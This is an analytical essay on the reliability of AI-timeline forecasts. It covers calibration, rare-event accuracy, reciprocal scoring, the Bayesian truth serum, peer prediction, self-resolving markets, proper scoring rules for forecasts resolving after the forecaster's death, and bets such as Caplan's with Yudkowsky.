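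Good overall calibration can also hide errors in a small category. If 10,000 of the million questions were about AI and forecasts on them were 20 percentage points too low, the average forecast across all questions would be only 0.2 points too low as a result. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which draws on 353 million trades, makes the related point that the same market price can correspond to different probabilities in different settings.

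*The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the *PNAS* paper, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious, stating only that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty. That caution is justified for long-range forecasts, because the study covers only resolved questions and so leaves out every forecast for 2040 that is still open. None of its horizons comes close to the 25 years in Tetlock's data.

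### Unlikely events and conditional questions

Accuracy may also not carry over from ordinary events to very unlikely ones. In the tournaments that made superforecasters famous, the question writers aimed for events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that superforecasting methods beat several rivals on more than 400 such questions, with Brier scores 25% to 70% lower. They expect this benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested how rare events must be for that to happen.

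Testing forecasters' accuracy on very unlikely events would take many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a set of unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, and the true chance is 1%. It would take about 300 questions for there to be a 95% chance that at least one event happens. Superforecasters have been shown to be accurate in a range of probabilities that includes the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 implied by the median LEAP expert's forecasts, but not the 1% chance that XPT superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030.

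Conditional forecasting may be a separate skill too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", the systems did significantly worse. Researchers there are now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Unlike the development of AGI, the game can be replayed many times from the same point, so they can compare a forecast with the range of outcomes.

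### Is AI an exception?

In the same essay, Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one in September. Alexander notes that some experts don't see such misses as a problem, because they expect good forecasters using sound methods to miss sometimes.

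A single miss is consistent with that reply, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 5% chance will sometimes happen. Someone who treats that one event as proof of failure, ignoring the forecaster's other answers, repeats the mistake described by the forecaster's dilemma.

The reply is less convincing when the misses continue in the same direction for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a contest to forecast AI test scores that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the result fell in the "far right tail" of their forecasts. The superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, missed by the widest margin. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who drew on knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated.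 A different set of superforecasters then showed the same bias in the XPT.

Misses in successive years are stronger evidence than several misses at once, because forecasters have had time to learn from the earlier ones. The XPT superforecasters gave each of four AI results about a 10% chance on average. Even if we treat those results as a single surprise, forecasters in 2026 knew about it when they gave a 5% chance to a Millennium problem being solved. If both percentages were sound, the chance of both surprises was 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. That figure overstates the case for an anomaly, because people remember these two forecasts among hundreds for being so wrong. The AI Digest forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

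The bias may come from a habit that works well on most questions. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and expect little change. The XPT's "no change" formula did well over 38 questions for the same reason. But AI test scores change quickly, so forecasters who apply the habit to them will repeatedly guess too low. Anyone who relied on the historical record of Millennium problems would make the same mistake.

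If this explanation is right, the habit of expecting little change fails for AI, but other ways of forecasting can still work. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did better on the same tests, and some of the people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend. XPT participants also made large errors outside AI, expecting far more progress on hydrogen and carbon capture than there was. Recent forecasts of AI ability have tended to be too low, but the AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected progress much too early. Someone who had learned from that early record to distrust optimists would have made the recent errors worse.

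Moving superforecasters' AGI dates earlier to correct for their bias on test scores assumes that the same bias affects those dates, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that superforecasters haven't already corrected the bias themselves. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts gave almost the same median forecast for the length of software task AI could complete by the end of the year, so on that question superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did.

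## Can forecasters be scored against one another when there is no outcome?

A good record on near-term questions has so far been little help in choosing whom to trust about distant ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to score distant forecasts without waiting for the outcome, by comparing each person's answer with other people's. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods. They allow an organiser to score even a forecast about 2100 within days.

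Paying people this way turns forecasting into a game, because each person's best answer depends on what the others write. The designers look for rules that make honesty an *equilibrium*, meaning that someone who expects everyone else to be honest can't gain by being dishonest.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these methods. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Suppose a member of one team predicts that the other team's median probability of transformative AI arriving by 2100 will be 45%, and it turns out to be 40%. The penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the organiser can award the prize without waiting until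 2100.

This rule does not obviously reward careful research. In the paper's example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick web search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, since anyone who departs from the common answer loses the prize.

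Only the last one remains if we also assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person does, and that everyone believes all who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna's answer only by doing the work themselves.

The third assumption is doubtful for AI dates. People who have studied the subject for years still disagree by decades, and months of discussion in the XPT changed neither side's views much. If Bob knows that Anna works hard but not what she will conclude, he may score better by finding out what people like Anna usually say than by studying AI.

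Forecasters also have a reason to move their answers towards what everyone has already read. Suppose they all know of a published median of 2040 for AGI, and one forecaster's own research points to 2030. She trusts the two sources equally, so her honest answer is 2035. She therefore expects the other team's research to point to 2035 on average, rather than 2030. If the other team answers honestly, she expects them to move halfway there from 2040, to 2037.5, so she should write 2037.5 to win the prize. If the others reason in the same way, she should write 2038.75, then a later date still, until everyone writes 2040 and the forecasts no longer reflect anyone's research.

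Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their formal model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information and care at least a little about being right. Caring about being right helps even when forecasters do start with shared information. If the forecaster in the example and everyone else cared as much about the truth as about matching the other team, she would settle on a date between 2036 and 2037, fairly close to her honest answer.

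The paper's remedy for private information is large teams that share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 members of the other team miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the median moves only if whoever finds the article persuades roughly half the team. The paper also suggests keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams, to prevent friends on opposite teams from agreeing on a number.

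### Two experiments

The first study tested whether people forecast as well when their target is an expert panel's forecast as when it is the actual outcome. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes. They gave a best guess and four other percentiles for each.

The researchers divided them at random into three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. In one group the prizes went to the people closest to the actual outcomes, and in another to those closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the researchers drew the winners by lot. The figures below show the median person's error relative to the average of the lottery group, so a more negative number means greater accuracy:

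| | Best guess | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot (433 people) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, the people who aimed at the panel did as well as those who aimed at the outcomes, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On the second measure, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

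That second result may reflect the measure, which adds up the squared distances from the outcome to all five percentiles and so rewards a narrow range even when a wide one would be honest. The people who aimed at the panel typically gave wider ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, so they may have scored worse because they expressed more uncertainty.

As Lehmann points out, the experiment didn't test the full method, in which two similar teams predict each other's forecasts. Its participants instead predicted the forecasts of a panel that they had good reason to think was better informed than they were. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which tied the exercise to those outcomes. An organiser who wants forecasts of AGI has no panel with a similar incentive.

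For the second study, the researchers recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. In the summer of 2020, the teams predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that a government didn't adopt, so each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median forecast. The two teams ranked the policies' effectiveness similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

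Such agreement could mean that both teams had found the truth, or that they had read the same things. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, recalls deciding that one paper on these policies was clearly the best, and suspects that a forecaster could find that paper and report its results. Most participants seem to have been honest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

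The teams also forecast deaths assuming no sudden change of policy, and researchers could later compare those forecasts with the official count. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The official count was just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021 alone. A forecaster who had expected 317,000 deaths in 2021 would probably have lost money by submitting that forecast.

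### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward people for opinions that others don't expect. The *Bayesian truth serum* asks everyone for an answer and for an estimate of how many people will give each answer. The main part of the score is

ln(share who gave this answer ÷ average predicted share for this answer),

where the average is a geometric mean. People therefore gain if their answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It adds up, over all the possible answers,

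actual share × ln(this person's predicted share ÷ actual share),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose an organiser asks a large panel whether AGI will exist by 2050. Everyone agrees beforehand that the evidence is either strong, in which case 60% of the panel will have come to believe it, or weak, in which case 20% will, and that the two cases are equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, a believer thinks there is a 75% chance that the evidence is strong and expects half the panel to say yes. A doubter puts that chance at one in three and expects a third of the panel to say yes. If everyone is honest, the first part of the score is:

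| | If 60% say yes | If 20% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "no" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

A believer expects a score of about +0.11 (0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59) for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no. A doubter expects −0.28 for yes and +0.05 for no. Both expect the best score from answering truthfully, even though doubters outnumber believers in only one of the two cases.

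None of these numbers depends on whether AGI exists in 2050. If 60% of the panel say yes, those who said yes get +0.34 either way.

Honesty is an equilibrium here only if the panel is large, its members start from the same beliefs, and people who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about what everyone else thinks. Lehmann notes that in published data respondents often start from very different beliefs. Someone who thinks that most AI researchers have talked themselves into early dates, for example, won't treat their own opinion as a sign of what researchers believe. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so an organiser would have to divide the possible dates into periods.

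Most tests of the truth serum have not really tested it, because the researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. People asked to make a hypothetical choice said they would give 77%, while a third group, given the same hypothetical choice but told that honesty paid, said 47%. But those people already knew, or could easily work out, how generous they were, whereas forecasters can't find out when AGI will arrive by being more candid.

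### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), requires only one answer from each person. The organiser uses that answer to make the prediction about other people on the respondent's behalf. In the AGI example, if a panelist says yes, the organiser records a 50% forecast that another randomly chosen panelist will say yes. If the panelist says no, the organiser records a 33% forecast of a yes. A proper scoring rule then grades the forecast against the other panelist's answer. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, a believer expects −0.69 for an honest yes and −0.75 for a false no. A doubter expects −0.64 for an honest no and −0.69 for a false yes.

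Honesty is again an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs and reacts to evidence in the same way, but now the organiser must also know those beliefs and reactions. To learn when experts expect AGI, the organiser would first have to know how often experts with each kind of evidence say yes.

Panelists score higher in another equilibrium, where everyone gives the same answer whatever they believe. If they all say no, each gets ln(2/3), or −0.41, which is more than anyone can expect from the honest equilibrium. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple version of this game many times. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than workers who received a flat fee. The result probably overstates the danger for real forecasting, because the players had many rounds to learn, could see exactly what each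 combination of answers paid, and needed no effort to tell the truth.

Another team tried to test peer prediction for long-range forecasting but used short-range questions and assumed the results would carry over. Lehmann found the study unconvincing, partly because every group's average error was larger than a random guesser's.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters see one another's answers. People take turns to state a probability, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every turn, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If the last forecast is *r*, a person who moved the market from *q*₀ to *q* receives

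r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who raises the probability of AGI by 2050 from 30% to 40% gains 0.07 points if the market closes at 50% and loses 0.07 if it closes at 20%. People who repeat the previous forecast score zero, so they gain nothing from the lazy equilibrium that spoils peer prediction.

A person who forecasts just before the close might profit by misleading the final forecaster. The organiser therefore pays the last few people a flat fee and scores only those who forecast well before them. By the close, so many others have added their own evidence that an earlier forecaster has little influence on the final figure.

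The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much each person knows. The paper gives an upper limit on the gap between a forecaster's own belief and the final figure he or she should expect. To guarantee that this gap stays below one percentage point, 45 later forecasters are enough if everyone's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, but it takes 461 if the evidence is right only 55% of the time. Evidence about AI several decades from now is probably closer to the 55% case.

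The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and know all this about one another. Each forecaster's evidence must be somewhat informative, and different evidence must lead to different beliefs. Finally, if we already knew the true answer, knowing one forecaster's evidence must not help us predict another's. Ordinary prediction markets rely on most of the same assumptions, but they have a real outcome to correct them when the assumptions fail.

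The last assumption is the hardest to accept for AI forecasts, because many forecasters study the same few graphs. Suppose five people start from 50%, and each sees evidence for AGI by 2050 that is right 70% of the time. If the evidence is independent, their combined forecast should be about 99%. If all five have looked at the same graph, the combined forecast should still be 70%. If the members of a market treat that one graph as five independent pieces of evidence, the market will climb to about 99% and reward each of them for pushing it there.

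Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. The evidence for these methods is thin, and Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. He thinks their complexity is the main obstacle, since an incentive can't work on people who don't understand it.

### An error that everyone shares

Even if everyone understood the rules and answered honestly, a score based only on forecasters' answers could not reveal a mistake they all made. Let *T* be the year AI arrives, *b* the error that all the forecasters share, and *e* the rest of one person's error. That person's date is *T* + *b* + *e*. The other team's median is *T* + *b* + *m*, where *m* is the median of that team's individual errors. The reciprocal score depends on the difference between the two, *e* − *m*, so the shared error cancels out, however large it is.

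Suppose AGI arrives in 2060 and the other team's median was 2040. A forecaster who said 2041 has a reciprocal penalty of 1, and one who said 2058 has 18², or 324. Against the actual date, their penalties would be 361 and 4, so reciprocal scoring would have favored the less accurate forecaster. It would do the same if the teams had been twenty years too late.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, from AI and from every other source. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives this as one reason to prefer the tournament's forecasts to another group's, since skill at predicting peers "may correlate with actual accuracy".

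The tournament's later results give little support to that idea. The same pool of people underestimated AI progress on all four milestones described earlier, and the superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates of risk, underestimated it most. Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was also unrelated to views about long-term risk. If skill at predicting peers were a good guide to accuracy, the less worried participants would probably have been more accurate too.

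The missed milestones show that forecasters in this pool erred in the same direction about AI, which reciprocal scores can't detect. The misses don't prove that the low estimates of risk were wrong, because someone can expect rapid progress and little danger.

The link between good reciprocal scores and low estimates could have arisen without any difference in skill. Imagine a pool of 100 people in which 70 put a risk at 1% and 30 put it at 10%, and everyone assumes that the others think as they do. The median is 1%, so the 70 predict it perfectly and the 30 miss it by nine points. If 70 people had put the risk at 10% and 30 at 1%, the more worried group would have gotten the perfect scores. Something like this may have happened in the XPT, where the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of long-range AI risk. But people who understand their opponents'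 arguments may also be better informed in general, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Effort, honesty and knowledge

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who invented reciprocal scoring, call comparisons with other forecasters a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* and recommend treating them "warily, as imperfect proxies for objective metrics". Forecasters who expect no feedback for decades have little reason to do research, and the score is meant to give them one. They argue that accuracy should follow whenever there is "latent crowd wisdom", so the score would not make a group more accurate if its members knew nothing useful about the question.

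Some evidence supports the claim about effort. In the 2021 experiment, people who aimed at the panel spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for those who aimed at the outcomes and 37 for the lottery group. Lehmann describes a clearer test of a related method, *peer betting*, in which people bet on each other's answers. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen, and could see a marble from that box each time they completed an extra unpaid task. Those who bet on the true answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on each other's answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. The extra work also made their guesses more accurate.

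That work was useful because every marble was evidence about which box was the right one. A forecaster is much less certain to learn anything reliable about AI in 2050 from an extra evening of reading.

Under the 2022 proposal, these scores should be trusted only if they make estimates less noisy or less biased, or help predict things that researchers can check. Less noise would be a poor reason to trust forecasts of AI, because noise would fall to zero if everybody copied the same published median. Checking predictions is more useful, and the proposal recommends pairing each question about an outcome with one about other people's forecasts, so that researchers can later see whether the people who did well on one also did well on the other. Researchers will be able to make this comparison over eight years using the XPT questions that resolve in 2030.

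Another method, *choice-matching*, links the distant question to one that will be resolved sooner. In an example from Lehmann, people estimate how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and the chance that a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends on the accuracy of their own 2030 forecast and the average accuracy of the 2030 forecasts from everyone who gave the same answer for 2100. A fusion sceptic who expects other sceptics to be right about 2030 therefore does best by answering honestly about 2100, because that answer places them in the same group.

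This works only if people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the near one. In the XPT, the participants most and least concerned about AI risk agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. If groups with very different views of 2100 make similar forecasts for 2030, a forecaster can expect about the same reward from joining any of them.

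## Can a scoring rule reach beyond the forecaster's lifetime?

Most people who forecast AI for 2100 will be dead by then, and nobody alive today will learn how a forecast for 2500 turned out. Peer-based scores can reward forecasters sooner, but only for matching one another. Whether an ordinary proper scoring rule can help depends on its purpose. As *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes, people use these rules both to motivate forecasters and to measure their accuracy. Motivating forecasters requires a reward they care about, while measuring their accuracy requires that someone, not necessarily the forecaster, sees the outcome. Philosophers also use scoring rules as a standard for comparing beliefs, which requires neither a reward nor an observed outcome.

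### Rewards for forecasters who may be dead

Suppose an organiser promises to pay a forecaster 1 minus their Brier score, in thousands of dollars, but only if the forecaster is alive to collect. The forecaster believes the event has probability *p* and reports *q*. Let *a* be the forecaster's chance of being alive on payment day if the event happens, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The expected payment is

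pa[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)b[1 − q²],

which is highest at

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is the probability of the event given that the forecaster is alive to be paid. Other strictly proper rules give the same answer, because a dead forecaster gets nothing, regardless of what they reported.

If the event has no effect on survival, *a* equals *b*, they cancel, and the best report is *p*. Old age therefore gives forecasters no reason to lie about 2100, but it leaves them very little reason to work hard on the forecast. Someone who believes 30% and carelessly writes 50% gives up an expected $40 of the prize. With a 5% chance of living to the end of 2100 and interest of 3% a year, that $40 is worth about 22 cents today.

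Forecasters can raise their expected payment by misreporting their beliefs when the event changes their chance of survival. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, would have a 50% chance of surviving it (*a* = 0.5), and is otherwise sure to be alive (*b* = 1). The best report is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. For human extinction *a* is zero, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. An organiser who knew *a* and *b* could make honest reporting best again by multiplying the payment for a "yes" outcome by *b*/*a*, which is 2 for the disaster, but no multiple works for extinction because nobody would survive to be paid.

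The timing of payment can push reports the other way. Suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive by 2100 and pays as soon as it resolves. A middle-aged forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, nearly all of it in the next few decades. She has an 80% chance of being alive to collect if AGI arrives, but only a 1% chance if it doesn't, because the question then stays open until 2100. She does best by reporting about 99%. The organiser could avoid this by paying everybody on the same date, but if AI extended lives, forecasters would still be more likely to be alive to collect if AGI arrived than if it didn't.

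A forecaster who expects to lose interest before a question resolves has no more reason to care about the score than one who expects to die first. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a highly ranked forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. A "yes" could come at any time and earn him many points, but a "no" would probably take five years, and he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

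The same formula gives the size of the distortion on websites that average scores only over the time a question is open. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The first two weeks' share of the score takes the place of survival in the formula. That share is all of the score if the question resolves "yes" (*a* = 1) and 2/52 of it if the question resolves "no" (*b* = 2/52), so a forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

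The formula also applies if the forecaster is certain to survive but the prize may lose value. Suppose AGI would make everyone so rich that an extra dollar mattered only a tenth as much. Then *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 1, and somebody who gives AGI a 50% chance does best by reporting 9%.

Prizes for rank cause a different problem, because they can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* points out that organisers rarely pay people in proportion to their scores, and usually give prizes only to the top few. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 60%, they all tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If he says 61%, he wins the whole prize if the event happens, which he thinks is 60% likely.

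*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated a tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% after distorting one answer, and 17.3% after distorting two. The gain from distortion was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions, but a contest about when transformative AI will arrive has only one question.

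### Two forecasts that no grader can separate

A grader can score a forecast after its author has died, because the limit on measurement is the date of the last observation. Vernor Vinge died in 2024, but his range of 2005 to 2030 for superhuman intelligence will still prove right or wrong by the end of 2030.

Suppose two forecasters, D and E, agree on the probability for each year through 2050, and those probabilities add up to 30%. D spreads the other 70% evenly over the century centred on 2100, and E spreads it evenly over the century centred on 2500. Their logarithmic scores will be equal in 2050, as with any two pending forecasts that differ only about later years.

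A different proper scoring rule wouldn't help. Under any proper rule, neither D nor E can expect a better score from submitting the other's forecast. But D and E give identical probabilities to everything a grader could see by 2050, so they agree on the expected score of each forecast, and the two expected scores must be equal. A rule that favored the earlier date would give E a reason to submit D's forecast instead.

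Another fifty years without the AI, to the end of 2100, would begin to distinguish D from E. D would have 35% of its probability left and E 70%, a Bayes factor of 2 in E's favor.

Whether a good score up to 2050 is a reason to trust the same person about later centuries depends on what connects the two parts of the forecast. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving each year, forever, which implies a 99% chance by 2500. Another expects 1% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, perhaps because the easy ways to improve AI will have run out, which implies about 50% by 2500. They will have the same score in 2050, so a listener could choose between them only by judging the argument for a slowdown.

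If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to grade the forecasts. A grader in 2100 could score forecasts of extinction only if humanity had survived, so people who gave extinction a 0% chance will have the best score whenever anyone checks. This is an extreme case of the forecaster's dilemma.

### Comparing beliefs without an outcome

The statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage imagined a miser who receives a dollar for attaching numbers to statements, then repays part of it according to the Brier score. Suppose the miser gives 60% to transformative AI arriving by 2500 and 20% to it not arriving, although the two should add up to 100%. The penalty, averaged over the two statements, is 10 cents if the AI arrives and 50 cents if it doesn't. Answers of 70% and 30% would cost 9 cents or 49 cents, saving a penny either way.

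Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, used the same mathematics without the money. Joyce argued that a degree of belief should be accurate, and that it is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth or 0 for a falsehood. The miser's original beliefs are therefore defective even if no money is at stake, because another pair would be closer to the truth whatever happens. Joyce proved that, under certain conditions on how accuracy is measured, any beliefs that break the laws of probability have this fault. We can make the comparison without waiting until 2500, because the result doesn't depend on what happens.

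The argument applies to dates as well. AI that arrives by 2100 has also arrived by 2500, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. Suppose someone gives 40% to arrival by 2100 and 30% to arrival by 2500. These are the sums of the two Brier scores for that pair, and for a person who gives 35% to both deadlines:

| | 40% by 2100, 30% by 2500 | 35% by each |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2100 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
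| Arrives between 2101 and 2500 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not by 2500 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The 35% pair is more accurate in all three cases, but this shows only that the first pair is faulty. The person might decide that 40% was too high or that 30% was far too low, and any pair that gives the later deadline at least as high a probability would pass the test.

In the survey that Grace and colleagues reported, the forecast dates for two nearly identical events were almost seventy years apart. If the events are really the same, the survey has a fault of this kind. Accuracy arguments would then show that a person who held both forecasts had to change at least one, but not which one.

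In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used expected accuracy to argue for a rule about changing one's mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2030. She gives a 30% chance to AI passing it and AGI then arriving by 2100, and a 20% chance to AI passing it without AGI arriving by then. If she plans now to give AGI by 2100 a probability of *r* once AI passes the milestone, those two cases add 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.2r² to her expected Brier score. That sum is lowest at r = 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which is also the answer from Bayes' theorem. The calculation is the same for the forecaster paid only if alive, except that survival replaces passing the milestone. Someone paid that way therefore reports the probability they should hold on learning that they had survived.

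This constrains how a forecaster should revise a belief about 2100 in response to news, but not what probability they should start with. Suppose forecaster F gives AGI by 2100 a 10% chance and forecaster G gives it 60%. F expects a Brier score of 0.09 for their own forecast and 0.34 for G's, where lower is better. G expects 0.24 for their own and 0.49 for F's. A proper scoring rule guarantees that each expects to be the more accurate, and neither has broken a law of probability.

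We can't settle the matter by choosing the forecaster who expects the better score given their own beliefs, because that expected score, p(1 − p), rewards confidence. F's 0.09 is better than G's 0.24 because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is, and a forecaster who was certain of any date would expect a perfect score of zero. Sempere and Lawsen show how the same effect can distort a forecasting website. A person with an average Brier score of 0.09 who wants to improve it should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when they know the probability exactly.

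In his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Richard Pettigrew does recommend particular probabilities for a person who has no evidence. A cautious person might then choose the probability with the least bad worst case. For a single yes-or-no question this is 50%, which gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while any other answer risks a larger one. But the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are "by 2100", "from 2101 to 2500" and "later or never", the same reasoning gives each a third, so the chance of arrival by 2100 falls from 50% to 33%. People who forecast AI also do have evidence, and they disagree about what it implies.

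Philosophers dispute whether accuracy can explain why beliefs should follow the evidence. Meacham describes how Pettigrew and Joyce defended the view that it can, and raises objections. Philosophers also dispute whether the evidence always supports exactly one degree of belief, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the Uniqueness Thesis. If the thesis is true, at most one of F and G can have responded correctly to any evidence they share, but a scoring rule still couldn't identify which.

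Even the argument for obeying the laws of probability depends on how one measures accuracy. Under absolute error, the miser's 60% and 20% have a total penalty of 0.6 if the AI arrives and 1.4 if it doesn't, and so do 70% and 30%, so the second pair no longer has an advantage. Joyce's conditions rule out absolute error, but Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of those conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later versions usually assume a strictly proper rule, according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. That assumption is reasonable for anyone who already wants honest forecasts, but it makes the argument less independent of that aim.

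### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance. If there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The terms give a rough threshold for each man's beliefs. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he gains on average if the chance of doom is above 50%. If he values money 2% less for each year he has to wait, the threshold falls to about 35%. He also has to spend the money before doom comes, since any savings would then be worthless to him.

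A bank loan would have been a better deal for Yudkowsky. The bet amounts to borrowing $100 for thirteen years at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and he wouldn't have to repay a bank after the world ended either. He presumably accepted to make a public point. Caplan similarly criticizes pessimists in general, saying he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the few years left.

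In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. Doubling the money in less than four years means an interest rate of more than 19% a year above inflation. Colbourn had already accepted €10,000, paid to a campaign group he supports, in a bet that runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom, while the other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year.

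A single bet with a threshold of 50% can't distinguish a person who assigns a probability of 51% from one who assigns 90%, because both would take the pessimist's side. To learn the person's probability, an organiser would have to offer small bets at many odds and see where the person switched sides. Paying the pessimist in advance also doesn't solve the problem of old age, because if a bet ran to 2100, the pessimist could spend the money and die long before repayment was due.

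### Charities, heirs and later traders

A bet can pay an organisation that outlives the bettors. Kurzweil and Kapor's stake on the Turing test goes to a charity of the winner's choice, so a bettor who cares about that charity has a reason to be honest even if he might die first. In the formula, *a* and *b* become the value of the donation in each case. They are roughly equal if the charity will need the money with or without advanced AI. If AI might cure the disease that the charity fights, a forecaster would again have a reason to report too low a probability. The donation could not be paid after extinction, because the charity would no longer exist.

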